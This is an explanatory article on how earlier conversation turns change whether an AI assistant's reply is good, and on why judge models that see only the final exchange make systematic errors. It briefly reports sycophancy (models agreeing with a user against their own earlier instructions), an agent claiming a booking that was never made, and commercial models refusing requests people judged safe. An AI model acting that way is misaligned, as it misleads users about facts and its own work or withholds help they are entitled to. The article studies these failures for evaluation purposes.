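# Evaluating whether AI assistants and judge models track conversational context

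## How earlier turns change what counts as a good reply

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini state a limit once, correct themselves, or mention an illness or a deadline, and expect the assistant to keep track. A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply. The *context* of a message is everything the user and the assistant have said before it in the same conversation, excluding any memory a product carries over from older conversations. The *final exchange* is the last turn. Evaluators often look only at the final exchange, although earlier turns can determine whether the reply was good.

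Suppose a customer asks a café's ordering assistant for coffee and a pastry for two, with a $15 limit. The assistant proposes two lattes at $4.50 each and an almond croissant at $4. The customer then mentions a nut allergy, so the assistant replaces the almond croissant with a blueberry muffin at $3.50. The customer chooses a plain croissant at the same price instead. When the customer then writes "Confirm my order", the assistant correctly replies that it has confirmed two lattes and a plain croissant for $12.50.

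Changing one earlier detail can make the reply wrong even if the final exchange stays word for word the same. If the limit were $12, the order would be 50 cents over. If the allergy were to milk, the customer would have bought lattes that are unsafe for them to drink. If the customer had rejected the plain croissant and kept the muffin, the assistant would have confirmed the wrong pastry. Earlier turns can also make a reply better than it looks on its own. Holding the order to ask whether oat milk would do seems obstructive when only the request to confirm is visible, but it is the better reply to a customer who cannot have milk. A verdict that changes when the earlier turns change is a *context-dependent label*.

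### Six ways context changes the verdict

The six effects below overlap. For instance, the customer's allergy is a fact about a person, but in practice it is also an instruction about what to leave out.

Context determines what a word refers to. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a user who receives some alternatives, adds a budget, rejects an assumption and then asks "Which one would you choose?", which nobody could answer without the earlier turns. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test set) of conversations up to ten turns long, includes a harder case. A user has rearranged a schedule several times and asks for "the plan we had before we adjusted the workshop's ending time". The assistant has to identify that version, copy it faithfully and edit it, and the reply is wrong if it edits a different version, however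 well.

Earlier turns can set, change or withdraw an instruction. In another conversation from the same benchmark, the organiser of a children's film festival says at the start never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films about diverse cultures without repeating the rule. A historical drama rated 15 would fit the later request but break the rule. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a spoken counterpart to the written benchmark, includes speakers who correct themselves mid-sentence ("four yuccas, hmm no six") and rules that take effect only after the user says a certain phrase. Obeying a withdrawn instruction is an error, so an evaluator has to know which instructions are in force at the end of the conversation.

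Earlier turns can reveal a fact about the user, or about someone the user is looking after, that should affect a later reply. For example, a user who wants a restaurant for dinner mentions in passing that their girlfriend has nut allergies, and some turns later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. The recipe request tests whether the model recognises that the allergy matters. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues made sure the last message never asks for the fact directly, since a question like "Does my girlfriend have nut allergies?" would test recall instead. Gosai and colleagues describe a fact conveyed by sound rather than words, in a recording with heavy rain in the background of an early turn, which should affect the reply when the user later asks for advice on what to wear.

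OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary or ambiguous on its own can mean something quite different after signs of distress or harmful intent. For example, a question about the highest safe dose of a painkiller calls for a plain answer when the user has a headache, but for much more care when the user has earlier written about wanting to die. OpenAI also wants the model to avoid overreacting in ordinary conversations, so an alarmed reply can be wrong too.

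A good reply usually has to be consistent with what the assistant said earlier. In one *MultiChallenge* conversation, the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader and says to register the device after connecting to Wi-Fi. In the last turn, the user says that the Wi-Fi is connected and all that remains is to choose a book. Most of the leading models of the time agreed, contradicting the earlier instructions. Researchers call this habit of going along with the user *sycophancy*. Gosai and colleagues count only unwarranted reversals as failures, since an assistant should change its mind when the user brings new evidence. Judging a reversal therefore requires knowing both what the assistant said before and what the user said in between.

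Context changes the state of a task, which matters most for *agents*, assistants that act through software tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight while the airline's database holds no reservation. Permissions are also part of the state. If a user allows an assistant to delete files from a folder and later withdraws that permission, a deletion that was acceptable in the third turn is a violation in the sixth, even if the user says "tidy this up" both times.

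### Correctness and compliance

A reply can be good in the sense of being correct or of being compliant. *Correctness* means getting the answer right, such as the facts, the sum or the item the customer chose. *Compliance* means obeying a rule from the user, the operator (the business that deploys the assistant) or a safety policy. At the film festival, a well-chosen historical film with an 18 rating is correct but breaks a rule, whereas a gentle cartoon with no history in it is compliant but incorrect. Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* draws a similar line for businesses that build agents. Its ready-made graders measure correctness against a generic standard, and custom ones check an organisation's own policies.

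Whether a reply complies with instructions depends on which ones apply at that point in the conversation, and the most recent does not always take precedence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. Below them are system, developer and user instructions, in that order, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context can override implicitly. An instruction no longer applies if it conflicts with a higher one, or if a later message at the same level contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. If a customer asks a café's assistant for four coffees and then for six, the second request replaces the first. But if the café has capped discounts, the customer cannot remove the cap by telling the assistant to forget it, however recent the message. When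 it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant.

The e-reader reply is incorrect because the device still needs registering, but it doesn't disobey anyone, since the assistant's own messages have no authority in this scheme.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Mowshowitz reads the added pages as telling the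 model to adjust to context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so the document is more useful for judging replies than for predicting them.

### Judge models and what they read

People can read only a small fraction of what assistants write, so developers leave much of the grading to other models. A *judge model* is a language model or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) that scores, compares or labels another model's replies. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scoring training data, deciding whether a release may go ahead and ranking checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) as uses for judges. Benchmarks use judges to grade open-ended answers. In training, a judge can supply the reward, a number that training pushes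 the assistant to increase, so an error the judge misses goes uncorrected or is even rewarded. Moderation systems use classifiers to label messages and replies that break a safety rule.

Some checks don't need a judge model. For example, a few lines of code can confirm that the coffee order comes to less than $15. Anthropic recommends combining such code with model-based graders and human reviewers. Code is cheap to run and gives repeatable results, but it can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle free-form answers, but their results vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human judgments.

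*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the usual judging formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads a question and one reply and returns a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. A judge may also receive a reference answer to grade against. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring with uses that need an absolute score, such as reward modelling and grading against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A pairwise judge has to pick one reply as better even if both make the same mistake, such as confirming lattes for a customer with a milk allergy.

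Evaluators also choose how much of the conversation the judge reads. In *isolated scoring*, the judge sees only the final exchange. *SKG-Eval* (2026) includes a turn-only prompt of this kind and a history-aware prompt that supplies the earlier turns, both using a scale of 1 to 5. The turn-only prompt reserves a 5 for a response that fully and correctly addresses the user's message. The history-aware prompt lists contradicting the earlier conversation among the grounds for a 1. A judge given the turn-only prompt has no reason to withhold a 5 from the reply confirming the lattes.

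Both of those prompts ask for a score on a single reply, so a judge can score one reply without ignoring its context. The judge in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) also scores one turn at a time, with access to the prior conversation, a user profile and some stored memory.

*Conversation-level scoring* gives one verdict on a whole conversation, which evaluators can combine with marks for single turns. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), one evaluator checks each reply during a simulated conversation and updates a list of the user's targets. After the conversation ends, another evaluator scores the full dialogue on several quality dimensions. *InterMT* (2025) also has judges score at both levels, and compare either two turns or two entire conversations. A single overall verdict can hide where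 a conversation went wrong, so *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) grades every attempt at an answer, noting the turn in which the right answer first appears and whether the assistant still gives it at the end. This distinguishes an assistant that finds the right answer and then abandons it from one that never finds it, which a mark for the last turn alone cannot do.

### Contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* is two conversations that end the same way but differ earlier in a way that changes the right answer or verdict. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Same Words, Different Actions*, built such pairs for Chinese voice assistants, which must decide whether to stop talking when a user speaks over them. In their example, the user says "Oh right - gotta buy soy sauce". If the assistant is reading out a grocery list and has just reached the dark soy sauce, the user is only agreeing, and the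 assistant should carry on. If the user has declined to buy anything more and the assistant is offering ribs anyway, the same remark adds a new request, and the assistant should stop and listen.

*Pair accuracy* is the share of contrast pairs in which a system handles both members correctly. If one member of each pair requires the system to stop and the other requires it to carry on, a system that always stops scores 50% on single items and 0% on pairs. Tossing a coin also yields 50% on single items, but 25% on pairs. Easy Turn, a system that receives only the interrupting remark, stopped correctly at 99% of the interruptions but got none of these pairs right.

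The method depends on the endings being identical in everything the system receives. Zhao and colleagues matched the words but synthesised each recording separately and gave interruptions extra emphasis at the start. They note that a system might therefore respond partly to the sound. A system under test receives the two members of a contrast pair separately, unlike in pairwise comparison, where a judge reads two candidates side by side and chooses one.

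### The assistant's use of context and the judge's

A contrast pair, which can test an assistant or a judge, consists of two conversations with different earlier turns but the same final user message. When the pair tests an assistant, the earlier turns call for different replies to that message. When it tests a judge, both conversations also end with the same reply, but the earlier turns call for different verdicts on it. A judge that reads only the final exchange gets the same input both times, so if its verdicts are consistent, one of them must be wrong.

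A single score can easily conflate whether the assistant used the context with whether the judge did. Suppose a customer mentions a milk allergy and later orders lattes, but the judge is not shown the mention of the allergy. If the assistant confirms the order, the results will wrongly record a success. If it asks about oat milk instead, the judge may mark it down for not doing what the customer asked.

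Researchers separate the two questions by controlling what each model reads. Gosai and colleagues give every assistant an identical history and grade only its last reply, because assistants that wrote their own earlier replies would steer the conversation in different directions and the recorded follow-ups would stop making sense. Tannenbaum varies how much of the conversation the assistant receives, while the judge always reads all of it. In Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' study, the judge reads only the last reply and a yes-or-no question that a person wrote for that conversation, such as whether any of the dessert recipes contains nuts. The person who wrote the question knew about the girlfriend's allergy, so the score can measure the assistant's use of context even though the judge sees none of the earlier conversation. Judges that received the raw conversation in the same study agreed with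 experienced human raters only 36% of the time, so giving a judge the whole history does not ensure that it uses it well.

An assistant can also give a right reply without using the context. Many desserts contain no nuts, so an assistant that ignored the café customer's allergy could still suggest a safe one, such as a plain croissant. To test whether the assistant used the allergy, an evaluator has to change it, keep the closing message the same and check whether the reply changes accordingly.

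## How often people change a label when they see the conversation

The café examples show that context can change a verdict. To measure how often it does, researchers have people label the same message twice, once on its own and once with what came before it. Several of these studies predate today's assistants and are about online comments, which moderation classifiers at the time usually processed one at a time.

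### Online comments with and without the thread

The people who labeled most public datasets of *toxic* comments (roughly, ones rude enough to drive people out of a discussion) had not seen the rest of the thread. To find out whether this mattered, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave two separate groups of paid online workers the same 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group read only the comment. The other also read the comment before it (the parent) and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the researchers rounded their average to toxic or not toxic.

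The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group that saw the parent comment labeled nine of these toxic when the other group did not, and the reverse happened for four. For example, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" looked toxic alone, but it was replying to a comment that people might misinterpret a flame on a gay pride emblem, and was asking how.

Few of the comments were toxic, so a rate of 5.2% is large relative to the number of toxic comments. The workers without context labelled 11 comments toxic and the workers with context labelled 16, with only seven comments in common. If the workers with context were right, those without it labelled 95% of the comments correctly but missed nine of the 16 toxic ones.

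Some of the 13 changes may have nothing to do with context, because different people judged each version. If 30% of all workers would call a comment toxic, two panels of three will reach opposite majorities about a third of the time even when they read the same text. The study reports a statistically significant rise in the share of toxic comments, but nine changes to toxic and four away from it are weak evidence that context raises the share, since 13 tosses of a fair coin give nine or more heads about 13% of the time. A larger sample from the same pages is more convincing, with workers labelling 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it.

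Pavlopoulos and colleagues first tried showing workers more of the thread, but the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers therefore showed only the parent comment and made workers read it by also asking whether it was more or less toxic than the reply.

They also tested whether classifiers did better when given the parent comment, scoring them against labels from people who had seen it, and found no consistent improvement. The best score came from Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Adding the parent comment to its input raised its score from 79.3 to 81.9, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few labels depended on context, so the classifiers had few examples to learn from, and ignoring context lowered their test scores only slightly.

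Some of the same researchers then collected a larger set of paired labels for *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). They took 10,000 random posts from Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million. Ten people had already rated each post without context, and five new people rated it with the parent post in view. Each post has two scores: *s*<sub>oc</sub>, the share of raters who called it toxic out of context, and *s*<sub>ic</sub>, the share who did so in context. The difference, δ = *s*<sub>oc</sub> − *s*<sub>ic</sub>, is positive when context makes the post seem milder. For example, "Keep the hell out" would probably have a positive δ if the parent post had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

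The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of posts, almost the same rate as on Wikipedia, but here most changes were from toxic to non-toxic. Toxicity scores also fell with context more often than they rose (24.3% of posts versus 9.6%). Xenos and colleagues call their results consistent with the 2020 study, although the number of toxic labels in that study went up with context.

The difference in panel size may explain part of the tendency for scores to fall. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of calling a certain post toxic, whether or not they see the conversation. Ten raters will produce at least one toxic vote 40% of the time, and five raters only 23% of the time. The score would therefore fall more often than it rose even if context had no effect.

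To avoid comparing different people, Menini and colleagues had the same group of annotators label about 8,000 tweets twice, three months apart, first alone and then with one to five earlier tweets. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reanalysed the results. The label changed for 1,070 tweets, reported as 12%, and 81% of those changes were from toxic to non-toxic. Annotators were more likely to label a tweet non-toxic when they saw more earlier tweets.

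One of the three researchers then read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed to work out why. Context settled the label in 55% of cases. In another 31%, it should have made no difference, and the annotators had made a mistake. Most of those mistakes came in the first round, but some came in the second, where the tone of the earlier tweets may have misled people. The remaining 14% were so unclear that either label was arbitrary. Context therefore properly changed the label of 6% or 7% of all the tweets in the study, about half the share whose labels changed. This breakdown relies on one researcher's judgement.

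The reanalysis may also help explain why the direction varies. In a sample of 250 changed labels, tweets that stopped looking toxic mostly followed a neutral conversation and often contained swearing used only for emphasis. One, which followed a tweet about a man found inside a python, cursed snakes and cheered on the mongooses that kill them. Tweets that started to look toxic most often followed a hostile conversation, and some were sarcastic. In a collection full of swearing, context can make many comments look less toxic. On Wikipedia, few comments looked toxic on their own, so context had more opportunity to reveal veiled insults. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the studies also differed in their raters and in how much context they showed.

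### Harmful-looking requests in safe and unsafe contexts

Deciding whether to answer a request that looks harmful is more pressing for an assistant than deciding whether a comment is rude. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge such requests in contexts designed to make them safe or unsafe. The benchmark's 450 queries cover 45 categories of harm and come from SORRY-Bench, an existing test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Each query is paired with one safe and one unsafe context, making 900 items, and about 21 people judged each item.

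*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), which reuses this material in simulated conversations, gives the example of a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. The user could be preparing a scam, but might also be a marketing student who wants to know how parody and fan accounts work. CASE-Bench describes such circumstances using *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who shares it, who receives it, what and whom it is about, and the terms on which it is shared.

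Sun and colleagues chose the number of raters with a power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs to detect a difference reliably. They then used a z-test, which compares the observed difference with the variation expected by chance. The result was p < 0.0001, meaning that if context made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 such experiments.

This is strong evidence that context affected people's judgments, but a p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. With nearly 19,000 judgments, a shift of about three percentage points could pass the same test if the judgments were independent. Sun and colleagues call the effect substantial, and they write in their plain-language summary that people judge safety "very differently" depending on the situation.

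Zheng and colleagues left out four of the 45 categories because people's judgments hardly changed between the two contexts. People judged every request about child-related crimes unsafe in both. Their judgments also did not change significantly for requests about evading law enforcement, explicit non-sexual content or promoting social stereotypes.

Sun and colleagues also compared people's judgments with language models' responses. They found notable mismatches, particularly for commercial models in safe contexts, where a model may refuse a request that people consider fine to answer. An evaluator who left out the context could easily mistake such a refusal for good behaviour.

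Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* data page lists how often seven models, all now superseded, agreed with the majority of human raters. The rates range from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They combine safe and unsafe contexts, so they cannot show whether the models were too cautious or too permissive.

These figures also don't measure how much the models used the context. If the majority verdict differs between the two contexts for a fraction *f* of the queries, a model that ignores context can still match people on up to 1 − *f*/2 of the items. For example, it could reach 80% if the verdict changed for 40% of the queries. Pair accuracy is more informative because each query appears in two contexts, much like a contrast pair. With 78% on single items, GPT-4o could have gotten both versions right for as few as 56% of the queries.

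CASE-Bench describes the context in a text beside the query rather than in earlier turns of a conversation. Raters and models therefore find the relevant facts in one place, and the description can state that the person asking is a student. In a conversation, the user might have mentioned the course five turns earlier, and the assistant would have only the user's word for it. The benchmark tests whether a model weighs a known context as people do, but not whether it would notice that context in a conversation or be right to believe it.

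### Why natural and constructed rates differ

Pavlopoulos et al. and Xenos et al. drew their posts at random, so their figures of about 5% estimate how common context-dependent labels are on those forums. CASE-Bench instead gives every query one context meant to make it safe and another meant to make it unsafe. Its results measure how strongly context can affect a verdict, but not how often real users ask such questions in those contexts.

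Xenos and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples matters within a single collection, the two million posts in Civil Comments. They trained a model to predict which posts would be sensitive to context, then had people label the 250 it ranked highest and another 250 chosen at random. They counted a post as sensitive if its scores with and without context differed by more than the raters' combined standard error, which estimates how much the scores might vary by chance. Of the selected posts, 39.6% were sensitive, compared with 17.2% of the random ones. Even the random rate is well above the 5.3% for yes-or-no labels, because a score can move considerably without changing the label.

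How examples are selected also affects a judge's measured accuracy. A judge that ignores context but makes no other mistakes would score about 95% on random forum posts but only 50% on contrast pairs. Random samples are right for estimating how often such a judge will err in ordinary use, but contrast pairs are much better at revealing that it ignores context.

Xenos and colleagues found that giving the Perspective classifier the parent post had no visible effect on its average error across the whole dataset. But it clearly reduced the error on posts whose toxicity score had changed by at least 20 percentage points when annotators saw the parent. The earlier study may therefore have found no benefit from context more because of its test comments than because classifiers couldn't use the parent.

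The 5% figure does not apply directly to assistants. Many forum comments make sense alone, but checking whether an assistant confirmed the right coffee order requires knowing what the customer chose. Labels for assistants' replies may well depend on context more often. The toxicity studies cannot establish how much more often, because people labelled comments written by other people and mostly saw only one earlier comment.

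### When the people labelling disagree

A majority label doesn't show how divided the raters were. In CASE-Bench, votes of 11 to 10 and 21 to 0 produce the same label, although another panel could easily reverse the first. Xenos and colleagues instead score each post by the share of raters who found it toxic. If a score falls from 60% to 40%, the majority label changes to non-toxic, but the score shows that 40% of raters found the post toxic.

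People do not necessarily agree more when they see the context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement on 123 texts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. The researchers still treated the labels given in context as more reliable. That is generally reasonable, but in some cases in the reanalysis of the tweets, the earlier messages had apparently led annotators to the wrong answer.

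More information can settle some disagreements. Many of the tweets with arbitrary labels referred to events outside the conversation, and someone who knew about those events might have been able to judge the tweets. Other disagreements are about what counts as rude or dangerous. Xenos and colleagues recruited raters from seven English-speaking countries and did not try to control for differences in social norms. With more raters, researchers could estimate more precisely how opinion divides, but they still wouldn't know which side is right.

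If an operator's policy covers the case, the policy determines whether a reply is compliant, even if most raters would decide differently. When no policy applies, an evaluator who treats the majority label from an 11-to-10 vote as the correct answer will mark a judge model wrong for agreeing with nearly half the raters.

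## What a judge that sees only one turn must get wrong

A judge that sees only the final exchange must make mistakes when the same exchange deserves different verdicts in different conversations, however capable the judge is. A short calculation gives the lowest error rate it can reach.

### The error floor

Take all the conversations that end in the same exchange, *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the share in which the reply should pass rather than fail. A judge that sees only *x* and passes the reply is wrong in 1 − *p*(*x*) of these conversations, and one that fails it is wrong in *p*(*x*). Choosing at random doesn't help, because the error rate then falls between those two figures. The judge does best by giving the verdict that is more often right, and its error rate is then the smaller of *p*(*x*) and 1 − *p*(*x*).

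Averaging over all exchanges, each counted as often as it occurs, gives the floor:

error rate ≥ average of min(*p*(*X*), 1 − *p*(*X*))

Statisticians call this floor the *Bayes error*. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the lowest error any classifier can achieve. It depends on what the classifier receives. The formula omits *P* because the judge doesn't see it. If the judge saw *P*, the floor would never be higher and would usually be lower.

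The table works out the floor for a café's assistant, using invented figures.

| Final exchange | Share of all exchanges | *p*(*x*) | Best verdict | Lowest error | Adds to floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What time do you close?" / "Six o'clock." | 40% | 100% | Pass | 0% | 0 points |
| "Confirm my order." / "Confirmed: two lattes." | 40% | 90% | Pass | 10% | 4 points |
| "Confirm my order." / "Would oat milk be all right?" | 10% | 30% | Fail | 30% | 3 points |
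| "Same again, please." / "One flat white, coming up." | 10% | 50% | Either | 50% | 5 points |

A judge that sees only one turn will be wrong about at least 12% of these replies. None of these unavoidable errors come from the question about closing time, because the answer is right in every conversation. The largest share comes from "Same again, please", because the flat white is right only for customers who had one before.

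An assistant can reduce the number of errors that a single-turn judge must make by restating relevant context in its reply. If it writes "Since you can't have milk, would oat milk be all right?", the judge can see the dietary restriction but can't verify it.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, make the same argument without probabilities: a judge can safely treat two situations as one only if every possible reply deserves the same verdict in both. They also tested whether a better judge could make up for missing information, though what they withheld was a source document rather than earlier turns. Three judge models checked 1,100 claims, once without the document that should support each claim and once with it. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone, so guessing gives 50%.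 The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Three models are too few to show that no judge could do better without the document, and most of the numerical predictions Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed. But on these claims, having the document clearly mattered more than the choice of judge.

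The floor applies only to judges that lack the context, and a judge that has the context may still do poorly. In the same study, supplying the relevant knowledge for a set of dialogues raised balanced accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.9%. For summaries of long documents, supplying the source raised it from 68.9% to 70.0%.

### The limits on contrast pairs

In a contrast pair that tests a judge, the shared final exchange deserves a pass in one context and a fail in the other, so *p*(*x*) is ½ and the floor is 50%. A deterministic isolated judge gives both members the same verdict, so it scores 50% on single items and 0% on pairs.

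Many judge models answer with some randomness. Suppose a judge passes the reply with probability *q*, independently each time. It is right about one member of the pair with probability *q* and about the other with probability 1 − *q*, so its average on single items is still 50%. It is right about both with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which reaches its maximum of 25% when *q* is ½. A judge that passes the reply nine times out of ten gets 9% of pairs right.

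The 25% limit holds only if the judge reaches each verdict independently. A judge that sees both members of a pair together could work out that one must pass and the other must fail, then guess which is which. It would get half the pairs right without any context, so evaluators need to present the members separately. Chance also affects scores on a small test set. On 100 pairs, a judge that tosses a fair coin for each verdict will usually score between 16% and 34%.

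Translation researchers have used a similar design. *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) presents two sets of 200 pairs. For each pair, a system has to rank the right translation of an ambiguous sentence above a wrong one. The right translation can be identified only from the surrounding text, so a system that ignores that text scores 50%.

### Why the errors do not average out

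A judge that sees only one turn makes systematic mistakes. When the same exchange appears in different conversations, even the best such judge gives every copy the verdict that is most often correct, so it is wrong about all the exceptions. If its mistakes were random, they would affect good and bad replies alike, and a large enough sample would still show which of two assistants was better.

A judge that sees only one turn passes fluent, helpful-looking replies even when they break an earlier instruction, because such replies are usually good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this pattern from a deployed agent. The judge also fails short or unusual replies, which are more often faulty, even when the context justifies them, such as when the user has asked for one-word answers.

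In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an assistant told a user that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs, but it caught the mistake when it also saw the passages.

Real judges can also be wrong about which verdict is more common. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge check news summaries without the articles, it flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. Giving it the articles cut the false alarms to 31% of the correct sentences. A judge that flags too readily may therefore err mostly by failing good replies.

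Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a pastry recommendation, and 100 of them mentioned a nut allergy earlier in the conversation. Assistant A recommends the almond croissant to everyone. Assistant B does the same, but recommends a plain croissant to the 100 customers with the allergy. A gives 900 good replies and B gives 1,000. A judge that sees only the latest turn passes every reply, so both assistants score 100%. The judge is right about 1,900 of the 2,000 replies, or 95%, but it is wrong about A's replies to the customers with allergies, which are the only replies that make A worse than B.

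The judge can reverse the ranking. Suppose the 1,000 customers ask to confirm latte orders, and 100 of them have mentioned a milk allergy. A confirms every order, while B asks those 100 customers whether oat milk is all right. If such questions are usually unnecessary, the judge fails them. A then scores 100% and B scores 90%, although B is always right and A is wrong 100 times.

Acting on verdicts like these can make replies worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers using feedback from a judge that had seen only the answers, not the instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request without the specific requirements did nearly as much damage.

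Scoring sentences in isolation has hidden a real difference between translations. Other researchers had reported that a machine translation system matched professional translators. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professionals to compare that system's English translations of Chinese news with human ones. Excluding ties, raters who checked single sentences against the Chinese preferred the human version 86 times out of 189, which was not significant. Raters who checked whole articles preferred it 104 times out of 178, which was significant. In one article, the system had translated an app's name three different ways.

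*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives another example, the translation "2016 Python Cultural Festival". A rater would struggle to fault it without seeing the festival's different name in the previous sentence. But even when they saw only single sentences, raters who judged just the quality of the English preferred the human translation.

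Adding more isolated judges doesn't lower the floor, because their combined verdict still depends only on the final exchange. Panels of judges gain less than one might expect even when the judges have all the text they need. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimated the number of independent judges to which the panel was equivalent as

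*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of a different panel of ten at 3.5, and finds that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

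### Averaging the scores of single turns

Suppose a judge scores each turn of a ten-turn conversation out of 5. Nine turns earn a 5, but one earns a 1 because the assistant confirms lattes for a customer with a milk allergy. The average is 4.6. Another conversation earns a 4 on every turn and ends with the right order. The dangerous conversation has the higher average, even though every turn was scored fairly. A judge that sees only the turn with the mistake might also give it a 5, which would raise the average to 5.0.

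*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of identifying bad conversations on an Amazon voice-assistant platform. Averaging the scores of individual turns identified 54% of the conversations that expert annotators rated defective. A model trained on ratings of whole conversations identified 83%, but 22% of the conversations it flagged were not defective, compared with 16% for averaging. The turn scores already took surrounding turns into account, so missing context is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

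Using the lowest turn score instead would give the two café conversations a 1 and a 4. *Soda-Eval* (2024) finds the minimum more representative than the average because a conversation with a critical error can hardly be good, but most of its dialogues scored 2 under this method. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for running conversation benchmarks, uses the minimum by default. It notes that some benchmarks use the average and others the minimum, so their reported scores partly reflect that choice.

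The minimum is vulnerable to false alarms. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good turns, independently, about 40% of flawless ten-turn conversations will contain at least one failed turn. The minimum also penalises mistakes that the assistant soon fixes. In an invented example from Komma and colleagues, a user asks for the Giants score and gets the New York football team's. The user explains that they meant the San Francisco baseball team and gets the right information, and the researchers consider the conversation good. *SKG-Eval* requires each turn's score to depend on earlier turns but not on later ones, so under that rule a mistaken turn's score cannot reflect a later correction.

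### The case for isolated scoring

Scoring each turn in isolation requires less reading. In a ten-turn conversation, a judge that rereads the conversation so far before scoring each turn reads 55 turns in total, while a judge that sees only the turn it is scoring reads 10. Läubli and colleagues give cost as one reason why translation researchers usually had people rate single sentences.

They also give a reason about validity. Translation systems at the time handled each sentence separately, so any consistency between sentences was probably luck. Similarly, if an assistant receives only the last message, a judge that rewards consistency with earlier turns is partly rewarding luck.

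Many messages make sense without the history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a language model to classify messages in real conversations and found that 36.4% of those after the first turn were largely self-contained. However, an earlier rule can still apply to a self-contained message. The film festival organiser's request for historical films makes sense alone, but a good answer must respect the earlier limit on age ratings. The share of these turns that a judge can safely score in isolation may therefore be lower than 36.4%.

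History can also be distracting. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. With its earlier reply in view, the model carried over a setting that didn't belong, which introduced a bug. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns with the full history, even though the questions were no harder, but held up with a verified summary.

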